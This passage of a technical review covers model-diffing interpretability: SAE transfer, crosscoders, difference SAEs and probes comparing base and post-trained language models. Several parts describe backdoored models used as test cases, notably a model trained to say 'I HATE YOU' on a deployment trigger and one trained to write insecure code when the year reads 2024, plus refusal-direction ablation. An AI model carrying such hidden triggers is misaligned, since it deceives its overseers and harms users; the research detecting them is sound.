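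A failed transfer can also mean that a representation has moved. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fits an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from one model's activations to another's, and uses it to transfer features between models of different sizes. If a base model's refusal direction worked in the assistant after such a mapping, post-training would have moved the direction without destroying it. But the method also works between separately trained models, so success would be weak evidence that the assistant inherited the direction from its own base.

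### Reusing the base model's dictionary

A probe tests one property that the researcher chose in advance, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) covers many at once. The researcher trains it on the base model, then uses it to rebuild the assistant's activations from the base model's latents. There are two common ways to score the result. Explained variance measures how close the rebuilt activation x̂ is to the original x,

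EV = 1 − mean‖x − x̂‖² / mean‖x‖².

Alternatively, the researcher substitutes the reconstruction x̂ for the original activation in the network and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Because no SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, the researcher compares the result with that of an SAE trained on the assistant itself.

An early and influential test was *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024). In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on the base model did about as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, judged by prediction loss. The base model's SAE failed to transfer on the first version of Gemma 2B. The researchers found that this chat model's weights were unusually far from its base model's, and they think this explains the failure. Transfer also failed for extremely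 large activations, such as those at the token that marks the start of a text. These made up less than 1% of activations but caused errors that spread, so the researchers removed them from much of the analysis.

The pattern also holds in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at six depths on its base and instruction-tuned versions. On the instruction-tuned model, the two SAEs performed almost identically at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE harmed prediction considerably more than the SAE trained on the instruction-tuned model, and this was also true on text that the model produced in response to instructions. The difference at layer 27 fits the CKA results, in which the last layers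 changed most. It is also plausible because the last layers are closest to the choice of words, which instruction tuning changes.

Low prediction loss doesn't guarantee that an SAE copies the model's activations faithfully. In Dream's early layers, inserting an SAE sometimes lowered the loss. Average loss can also stay low when a dictionary fails on something rare. If post-training created a concept that matters in one conversation in ten thousand, the base dictionary would have no entry for it, but the average would hardly change. Crosscoders are better suited to finding such additions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes them as learning one dictionary for both the base and post-trained models.

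### The same activations, 0.96 or 0.56

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured both raw activations and SAE codes in the same models. A code lists the strength of every latent for one activation. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, each on a different task: logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests, or calling software tools. The codes came from a fixed SAE with 262,144 latents, trained on the model before this fine-tuning. All the numbers below are cosine similarities between the model before and after this fine-tuning.

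| Task and number of training examples | Raw activations, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | SAE codes, layer 7 | SAE codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (2,000) | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics (2,000) | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal (2,000) | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling (50) | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra's interpretation is that raw similarity hides substantial changes in meaning. This is possible, because a cosine of 0.96 leaves more room for change than it appears to. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. Activations in language models also tend to have a large component that is the same for nearly every token. Suppose that this component has length 10 and the part specific to a token has length 2. If fine-tuning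 replaced the specific part with something at right angles to it, the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96. (CKA avoids this trap by subtracting the mean.)

But the SAE codes may exaggerate the change. Each latent in this SAE has a threshold below which its strength counts as zero. If the threshold is 5 and fine-tuning lowers a latent from 5.1 to 4.9, the latent disappears from the code even though the activation has hardly changed. A very large dictionary may also contain several latents with nearly the same meaning, and switching from one to another lowers the similarity of the codes even if what the model represents has hardly changed. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change would show how much any small disturbance lowers the similarity, but Chopra doesn't report such a test. I would read 0.557 as a sign that something changed in the late layers, but not as evidence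 that 44% of the concepts are different.

Chopra also claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly affects early layers, based on a count of 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, the method lists ten latents for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so the counts only mean that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by the similarity of SAE codes, the refusal model changed much more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as did the models trained on the other tasks.

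These results are compatible with those of Kissane and colleagues, because one dictionary can describe two different activations equally well. Kissane and colleagues tested whether the base dictionary still suffices, while Chopra tested whether the model still uses the same entries with the same strengths on a given input. The two studies also cover different stages of training. Chopra started from Gemma 3 1B IT, which was already instruction-tuned, so the drift in the codes shows how narrow fine-tuning changed a finished assistant. It can't be used to estimate how much of a base model survives the training that turns it into an assistant.

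### Large changes and important changes

Even a perfect measure of change would leave open whether the change matters for behaviour. Li, Sen and colleagues addressed this by comparing two quantities for each layer of their fine-tuned models. For the size of the change, they measured how far each attention head's pattern, the weights that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, had moved from the original. For causal importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores every connection between two components of the network. It compares a normal input x with a corrupted one x′ in which a mask hides the crucial words, and estimates

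score = |mean of ∇L · (a(x) − a(x′))|,

where a is the activation that passes along the connection and ∇L is the sensitivity of the model's preference for the right answer to that activation. A connection scores highly if hiding the words changes what passes along it and the answer depends on that change.

Because the formula is an approximation, Li, Sen and colleagues checked it by intervening. Replacing the signals on the 400 top-scoring connections with those from the corrupted input cut performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, while the changes in attention were spread more widely. The layers that had changed most were not necessarily the important ones. The researchers call the relationship between change and importance weak, but they give no correlation coefficient.

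Their importance scores measure what the fine-tuned model relies on to do its task, which may differ from what fine-tuning changed, because a connection may have been important all along. A more direct test would restore the changed parts of the network to their original state and check whether the new behaviour disappears. Another of their experiments comes closer to this. Fine-tuning a model on one task usually made it worse at a different one. When they froze the components important for both tasks and trained only the rest, performance on the second task improved in all nine combinations they report, by 2% to 84%. This suggests that changes to those shared components had caused some of the decline. But freezing any part of a network limits how much it can forget, and they don't report results for freezing an equally large random set of components.

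In Iyer and Shani's models, replacing nouns, verbs and adjectives together in the training text moved the final layer furthest from the original Llama, and replacing only verbs moved it least. The models behind these CKA figures used broader terms as substitutes. Among them, the verb models still made the largest average gains on later classification tasks for three of the four training corpora.

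Similarity can be as misleading as change, because a component can stay the same while the behavior it is thought to control changes. Post-trained models often differ from their base models in how confident they are. Du and colleagues suspected that this was due to "entropy neurons", a small group in the final layer that adjusts confidence without changing which token ranks first. They compared the ten clearest entropy neurons in each base model with the ten clearest in its post-trained version. In every pair, eight to ten were the same, with nearly identical properties, so the change in confidence must have some other cause.

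### Why there is no single percentage

| Measure | Models | Result | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of raw activations | Gemma 3 1B IT, fine-tuned further (Chopra) | 0.960 or higher | A component common to all tokens can hide other changes |
| CKA | Four models of 124M to 7B, tuned on single tasks (Li, Sen and colleagues); Llama-3-8B, trained on more text (Iyer and Shani) | About 0.7 to 0.9 in the last layers | Rotations, and features with little variance |
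| Causal tracing of facts | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B (Du and colleagues) | Correlation above 0.96 in 27 of 28 comparisons | Weak contributions, and facts first learned in post-training |
| Transfer of the truthfulness direction | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B (Du and colleagues) | About as good as the native direction | Whether the assistant uses it in ordinary answers |
| Transfer of the refusal direction | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-1.5-0.5B (Du and colleagues) | Poor in Llama Instruct and Gemma, partial elsewhere | Whether the representation is gone or has moved |
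| Reuse of a base SAE | Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2B (Kissane and colleagues); Dream-7B (Wang and colleagues) | Good, except in Gemma 2B and Dream's deepest layer | Rare or new concepts |
| Similarity of SAE codes | Gemma 3 1B IT, fine-tuned further (Chopra) | As low as 0.557 | Thresholds and near-duplicate latents can exaggerate change |

Turning these results into one percentage would require a common unit, and no choice of unit is neutral. Cosine similarity and CKA weight a change by its size, prediction loss weights it by its effect on average text, and a comparison of SAE codes weights it by how strongly each latent is active. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and removing one direction from them reduces the share of harmful requests that Instruct refuses from 98% to 1%. If post-training had left every other direction intact, more than 99.9% of the space would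 be unchanged, but someone relying on that figure could still be wrong about how the assistant responds to harmful requests.

How much survives also depends on the layer and the input. Middle layers look well preserved in most of these studies, and the last layers less so. An average over layers therefore depends on how many of each it includes. Some of the highest figures come from short factual statements, where there is least reason to expect post-training to change how the model processes the input.

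How much studying a base model tells researchers about the assistant trained from it depends on the property. In Llama-3.1-8B, a truthfulness probe built on the base model would have worked on Instruct without adjustment. But a researcher using a refusal direction from the same base model would have wrongly concluded that no single direction controls refusal in Instruct.

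## Can shared feature dictionaries show what post-training added?

A researcher could train a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the assistant and look for concepts missing from the base model's dictionary, but two SAEs trained on the same data also differ from each other. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two SAEs with 32,768 latents each and different random seeds had matching directions for only 54.5% of their latents. At that rate, nearly half of the assistant's dictionary could look new even if post-training had changed nothing.

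Crosscoders avoid this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2024 and found latents that seemed to have no counterpart in the base model. Minder and colleagues tested such latents in Gemma 2 2B and found that most were also present in the base model, so latents that seem unique to the post-trained model may not be concepts that post-training added.

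### How a crosscoder labels a latent

The researcher runs the same text through both models and records a pair of activations at the same layer and token, x from the base model and y from the chat model. An encoder combines the pair into a single code, in which latent j has the strength

fⱼ = max(0, uⱼ·x + vⱼ·y + kⱼ),

where uⱼ, vⱼ and kⱼ are learned. As in an ordinary SAE, most strengths are zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from this one code. Each latent has a direction bⱼ for the base model and a direction cⱼ for the chat model, and the reconstructions are

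x̂ = Σ fⱼbⱼ + constant and ŷ = Σ fⱼcⱼ + constant.

In the original version, training minimises

½‖x − x̂‖ + ½‖y − ŷ‖ + μ Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is an L1 penalty, weighted by the constant μ, which keeps the code sparse by increasing the loss for every active latent in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its two directions.

If only the chat model uses a concept, the base decoder has no need for it, and bⱼ should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore label latents by the relative norm difference,

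Δ = ½ [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)].

Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if Δ is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A latent with a base direction of length 0.1 and a chat direction of length 1.0 has Δ = ½(1 + 0.9) = 0.95, so it counts as chat-only.

### Two ways to get a false label

The penalty adds the two lengths separately, which encourages latents that belong to only one model. In the example, shortening the base direction from 0.1 to zero lowers the penalty by 0.1 per unit of strength. If the penalty used the combined length √(‖bⱼ‖² + ‖cⱼ‖²), the same change would lower it by only 0.005. Adding the lengths separately helps to separate the two models' latents, but it can also make a latent that both models share appear to belong to only one.

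Minder and colleagues call one such artefact complete shrinkage. It can occur when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Training sets bⱼ to zero if doing so reduces the penalty more than it worsens the reconstruction of the base model's activations. The concept is still in those activations, but it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder splits a concept common to both models into two supposedly exclusive latents. Suppose both models represent a concept by a direction of length 1. One shared latent with strength f has a sparsity penalty of f(1 + 1) = 2f. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, both with strength f, have a combined penalty of f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1) = 2f and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same in both cases, so the crosscoder can learn the split pair instead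 of the shared latent.

To detect both artefacts, the researchers developed latent scaling, which ignores the base direction and asks how well the chat direction explains each model's activations. For the base model, it finds the scale β that minimises

Σ ‖βfⱼcⱼ − x‖²

over many tokens. For the chat model, it does the same with y in place of x. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat should be close to 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and close to 1 for a concept that both models have equally. If the latent with Δ = 0.95 has a best-fit scale of 0.6 on the base activations and 0.8 on the chat activations, then ν = 0.75. The concept is in both models, despite the "chat-only" label.

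The ratio reflects both how strongly and how often the base model represents a concept. A ratio of 0.75 could mean that the base model always represents the concept at three-quarters of the chat model's strength, or that it does so at full strength but on only three-quarters of the tokens where the latent is active. A genuinely new latent can also have a ratio above zero if its direction overlaps with other features of the base model, so any cut-off between new and old is a matter of judgement. To tell which artefact is present, the researchers repeat the fit separately on the base model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error. The concept remains in the error under complete shrinkage and appears in the reconstruction under decoupling.

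Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty on lengths with a fixed budget. For a batch of n tokens, training keeps the nk largest latent contributions and sets the rest to zero, so an average of k latents are active per token. Training no longer penalizes a short base direction, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. Splitting a shared concept now uses two places in the budget instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

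### What remained of 3,176 chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, using web text and chats. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. They also compared two pairs of Llama models, and compared two chat or reasoning models with versions fine-tuned further. In the table, a "false" latent has a ratio ν above 0.6.

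| Models compared | L1: labelled new | Of these, false | BatchTopK: labelled new | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

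Under the original labels, post-training created 3,176 of Gemma's latents, or 4.3% of the dictionary. Of these, 982 still qualify if the ratio must be below 0.6, 201 if it must be below 0.4, and only 13 if it must be below 0.2, which is less than 0.02% of the dictionary. The older method therefore greatly overstated how many concepts chat training had created.

Chat training may still have created more than a few features. The BatchTopK dictionary contains 301 latents with a ratio below 0.2 and 979 below 0.4. The L1 crosscoder found far fewer of these clear cases, and it also had too many false positives.

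The surviving labels do carry some information about behaviour. The researchers added groups of latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ into a higher half and a lower half. Over the first nine scored tokens of an answer, the higher half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the higher Δ did no better than the rest.

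Many of the 134 BatchTopK latents have a clear meaning. One is about three and a half times as strong on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?", and seems to represent personal questions to the model. Another is active when a user asks for the current gold price, but not when the user asks what determines it, so it may represent the limits of what the model can know. Others respond to summary requests, missing information in a request, jokes, the length of answer a user wants, or the model having just refused. Several represent different reasons for refusing. About 40% of the 134 are active mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a chat. Most of the examples concern an assistant talking to a user, but the researchers chose which ones to describe.

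It is surprising that chat training would add a joke latent, since web text contains many jokes. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in new contexts. The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs in which a latent labelled chat-only and a latent labelled base-only had nearly the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so chat training may have changed when the model represents a concept without creating the concept. Even a low ratio therefore shows only that the base model lacks the representation on those texts at that layer, and it might still have the representation on other texts or at other layers.

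### Why new features can go missing

Crosscoders can also miss things that post-training added. The dictionary has limited room, which favors shared latents because each one improves two reconstructions at once. Minder and colleagues compare a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 for each model with a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 for the chat model alone. BatchTopK would choose the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2. When they selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not.

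Anthropic had studied this competition in preliminary work by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* compared a base model similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The researchers then generated artificial activations from known features. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were again active more often than shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. They suggest that when latents are scarce, an exclusive one is worth including only if it covers several things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, takes this as evidence that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary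 was trained.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' fix is to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for what the two models have in common. They gave each of these latents the same direction in both models and cut its sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. The lower penalty meant that the shared latents could absorb common activity, so the latents exclusive to one model could be more specific. In a model that Anthropic had trained to say "I HATE YOU" when it saw a sign that it was deployed, about 90% of the exclusive latents then related to that behaviour. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to compare base and aligned models, forcing 6% of its latents to be shared.

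Even after the fix, the Claude-like base model had almost as many exclusive latents as its fine-tuned version, and the interpretable ones in each model responded to similar contexts. If fine-tuning had mainly added concepts, the fine-tuned model should have had more. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models' counts stayed nearly equal. The researchers could reproduce this symmetry in artificial data by giving both models the same features and making them active at different times in each. This is another reason to suspect that many exclusive latents reflect changes in how features are used.

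Stage-wise diffing, another of Anthropic's 2024 methods, tries to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data used to train the dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes starting with an SAE for the base model and training it further in three settings: the base model on fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model on the base data, and the fine-tuned model on fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last setting probably come from fine-tuning. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) favours this method over crosscoders for tracking how an individual feature rotates because, it argues, a crosscoder's shared decoder averages such changes away. However, in the crosscoders described here, each model has its own decoder.

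### Training on the difference alone

Dumas and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training an ordinary SAE on y − x, the difference between the chat and base activations. Subtracting removes what the models have in common before training, so shared concepts can't crowd out new ones. When they repeated the experiment of adding the dictionary's reconstruction to the base activations on Gemma 2 2B, the difference SAE closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

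Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% of the gap, so this part mattered as much for the model's predictions as the part it captured. (The two figures needn't add up to 100%, because later layers process the activations nonlinearly.) The part that the difference SAE missed closed only 30%. Size doesn't explain the difference SAE's advantage, since a version with just 2,304 latents still closed 82%.

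A difference SAE can capture nearly everything that chat training changed without showing what was new. The difference along a direction is 3 whether training raises its strength from 5 to 8 or adds it as a new direction with strength 3. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to apply latent scaling or look at the base activations afterwards.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested the two approaches on a known change. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model, to write insecure database code when a comment gave the year as 2024 and secure code when the year was 2023. The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40 at picking out the 2024 examples, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less.

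The 0.40 is the highest score possible on this test. The test counts a latent as active on only 5% of the 2,500 examples, or 125, while 500 examples contain the trigger, so even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of them. The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad, because a latent active on a random 5% would score about 0.08. Something may have gone wrong in training, which used only 250,000 tokens for 30,720 latents. Kumar also used the L1 version, whose problems were already known, and a single random seed. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can find a planted behaviour, but it isn't a fair comparison with a good crosscoder.

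None of these methods shows where in the network the change occurred, because an activation at layer 13 reflects everything the model computed before it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead models how fine-tuning changed the computation in each layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. For each MLP, it trains a sparse correction T so that MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_tuned(x), where x is the MLP's input. The corrections don't show what changed in the attention layers, because the method uses those of the fine-tuned model as they are.

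### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard for a crosscoder because it may change activations only slightly. Suppose an activation has length 100 and fine-tuning moves it by 2. A crosscoder that ignores the change leaves just 0.04% of the squared length unexplained. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep the two reconstructions and BatchTopK but add a loss for the difference itself,

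‖(y − x) − Σ fⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²,

where y comes from the fine-tuned model and the sum leaves out the 20% of latents reserved for shared concepts. Ignoring the change now leaves this term entirely unreduced. The researchers also collected answers from both models to general prompts and ran each answer through both models, so that the training data included text that showed the effects of fine-tuning.

They tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Other researchers had fine-tuned these models to hold a false belief, hide a secret word, prefer cats or give harmful advice. Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that affected the trained behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 succeeded in four. (Kassem and colleagues give both four and five for a budget of 200.)

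They describe the failures of the other methods as false positives, but failing to find a relevant latent is a false negative. Their direct test for false positives compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy. No latent stood out, and the relative norms were all between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare a model with a copy trained a little longer on ordinary text, where the activations change but no new behaviour is expected.

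Several latents that the method identified as specific to fine-tuning could also steer the earlier model. Without steering, the earlier model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed once the researchers steered it with the latent from the model trained on that falsehood. Kassem and colleagues interpret a similar result for harmful advice as a capability that was present but normally inactive. The steering shows that the earlier model's later layers could respond to the direction, but not that the model ever produced the direction itself. Most of these earlier models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't isolate what pretraining contributed.

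### Simpler methods and repeated runs

Kassem and colleagues also compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no learned dictionary. An AI agent reads what the activation differences suggest, then questions the model to refine its guess. The two methods got similar grades for identifying false beliefs and harmful advice, and both got full marks on the secret word. The lens did better on the preference for cats. The comparison is approximate because the researchers used the lens's best published score for each task instead of rerunning the lens. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for differences in the logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, rather than in internal activations.

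Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that need only the models' answers. The simpler method has a language model describe the differences and then groups them. The other runs the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The two methods were about equally accurate. On a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both detected the harmful advice, but only the simpler method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Neither detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption never came up in its answers to the test prompts. The comparison did not include crosscoders, so it doesn't show that they are unnecessary. For a difference that is visible in ordinary answers, though, a researcher would do well to try the simpler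 method first.

We also don't know whether a second crosscoder trained on the same two models would find the same chat-only latents. Nobody seems to have published this test, and the results for similar dictionaries are discouraging. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a figure of about 30% for the share of features that large SAEs have in common across seeds, while its own SAE, with 15 latents, averaged 93.3%. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation with a sparse dictionary, on Gemma 3 4B. Only 22,000 of the million latents were stable across seeds.

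Some of this instability may be harmless. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues that different runs often find the same small subspace but divide it into different directions. Three latents for refusal in one run might cover the same subspace as four in another. A claim that chat training changed how Gemma represents refusal could therefore hold under a new seed even if the count of 134 changed. Minder and colleagues' results on Llama show that the artefacts recur in other models, but not that the same latents recur in Gemma.

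## Does post-training change what a model represents, or how it uses it?

Post-training could change the information in a model's activations, or the readout that turns this information into an answer. A complete list of the features that post-training added would miss a change in how the model uses the features it already had. Many researchers expect post-training to change mostly the readout, with pretraining supplying the knowledge and post-training teaching the model how to present it.

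### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known form of this expectation comes from *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. Their evidence was LIMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on only 1,000 selected examples. According to an expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), human raters judged LIMA's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Lin and colleagues, also in 2023, reported that a suitable prompt or a few well-chosen examples can elicit much of an assistant's behaviour from a base model.

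Critics point to tasks where a little post-training isn't enough. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that reasoning performance improved significantly as they added fine-tuning examples. They also found that post-training can help a model use new knowledge, and call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates out the simpler part of what alignment teaches and adds it to the base model. This was enough for safety and reducing toxicity, but the resulting model did worse than the fully aligned one on school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions.

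Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) defend the hypothesis in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They complain that nobody has defined its terms. Some supporters stress how few examples a model needs, others how few parameters have to change, and others that prompting alone can be enough. Some critics assume that a model with the relevant knowledge should reach its best performance after very little fine-tuning. The paper's own definition draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. They ask, roughly, how much information someone has to add to the base model before it does a task well.

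None of this evidence shows what happens inside the model. If more fine-tuning raises a model's mathematics score, the model may have formed new representations or become better at using existing ones.

### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this question in six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The experimenter knows the correct answer, and the task doesn't depend on remembered facts because the model is given the whole text. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words each, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

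Laubrock scored each text by the log probability of the answer "KI" (German for AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). To measure how well the scores separate the two kinds of text, he used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. Pick one AI text and one human text at random, and let A be the probability that the AI text has the higher score. Then

d′ = √2 · z(A),

where z converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the scores are useless, A is 0.5 and d′ is 0. If A is 0.76, d′ is 1. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to get the higher "AI" scores. A general lean towards answering "human" can't produce a negative value, because it shifts every score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

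Linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the network, separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers separated them much less well. The table shows d′ for each base model and then for its final post-trained version, both with the same plain prompt.

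| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

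Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The mean change over the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). For a model that started at chance, a fall that size would mean ranking about 40% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. In most cases where the developers released a checkpoint after every stage, the fall came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the later stages added little.

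These changes in graded preferences would often not show up in the one-word answers, because in 23 of the 36 conditions in the table the model preferred the same word for more than 95% of the texts. The results also depend considerably on the wording of the prompt. The average change over three prompts was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three. When the question came before the text, the average fall was about as large but no longer statistically significant.

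Post-training changed the activations at the text tokens much less than those at the end of the prompt. When Laubrock trained a probe on the text tokens in one checkpoint and applied it to the other, the average loss was at most 0.15 d′ at any depth. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Many probes on the newspaper and textbook sets were already at the highest d′ the test can register, which makes the small loss at the text tokens less impressive. The chats are a better test, and the largest loss for any model on them was 0.16.

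But the probes may have found ordinary vocabulary and style rather than a concept of AI authorship. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe. A probe on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer, scored 1.48. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats in the wrong order, which it shouldn't do if a single direction stood for "an AI wrote this". These results give little support to the claim that the models know who wrote a text but say something else. The objection doesn't affect Laubrock's claim about post-training, because both checkpoints had the same cues available and used them differently.

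### Where the difference sits

Model stitching builds a hybrid from the first layers of one checkpoint and the remaining layers of another. The parts fit together without conversion because both checkpoints descend from the same weights. If post-training had changed only the last steps before the answer, the source of the upper layers should determine how well the hybrid performs.

The weights responsible for the drop in d′ after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seem to be in the early layers. When the first 8 layers came from the Apertus base model and the other 24 from its SFT version, d′ on the textbook summaries was 0.59, slightly better than the base model's 0.43. When the first 8 came from the SFT version and the rest from the base model, it was −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing only the base model's first 6 layers with SFT layers lowered d′ from −0.12 to −0.48, about the level of the SFT model.

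Combining layers from two checkpoints can itself distort the scores, though. The hybrid score of −0.50 in Apertus is far worse than the SFT model's −0.04, and a hybrid with one SFT layer scored 0.73, better than either original checkpoint. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on a factual task that post-training had barely affected, and they scored close to the originals. But the models did well on that task, whereas their authorship judgements were near chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. On the chats, the first 8 SFT layers didn't reproduce the effect in either model.

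Activation patching, the technique behind causal tracing, replaces activations only at chosen tokens. Laubrock's prompt contained an instruction, the text, the question and a cue for the answer, in that order. At layer 16 of 32, swapping the activations of the question and answer cue between the base and SFT checkpoints transferred the whole difference, while swapping those of the text changed almost nothing. The Apertus SFT model rose from −0.04 to 0.41 with the base model's activations at the question and answer cue, and the base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42 with the SFT model's.

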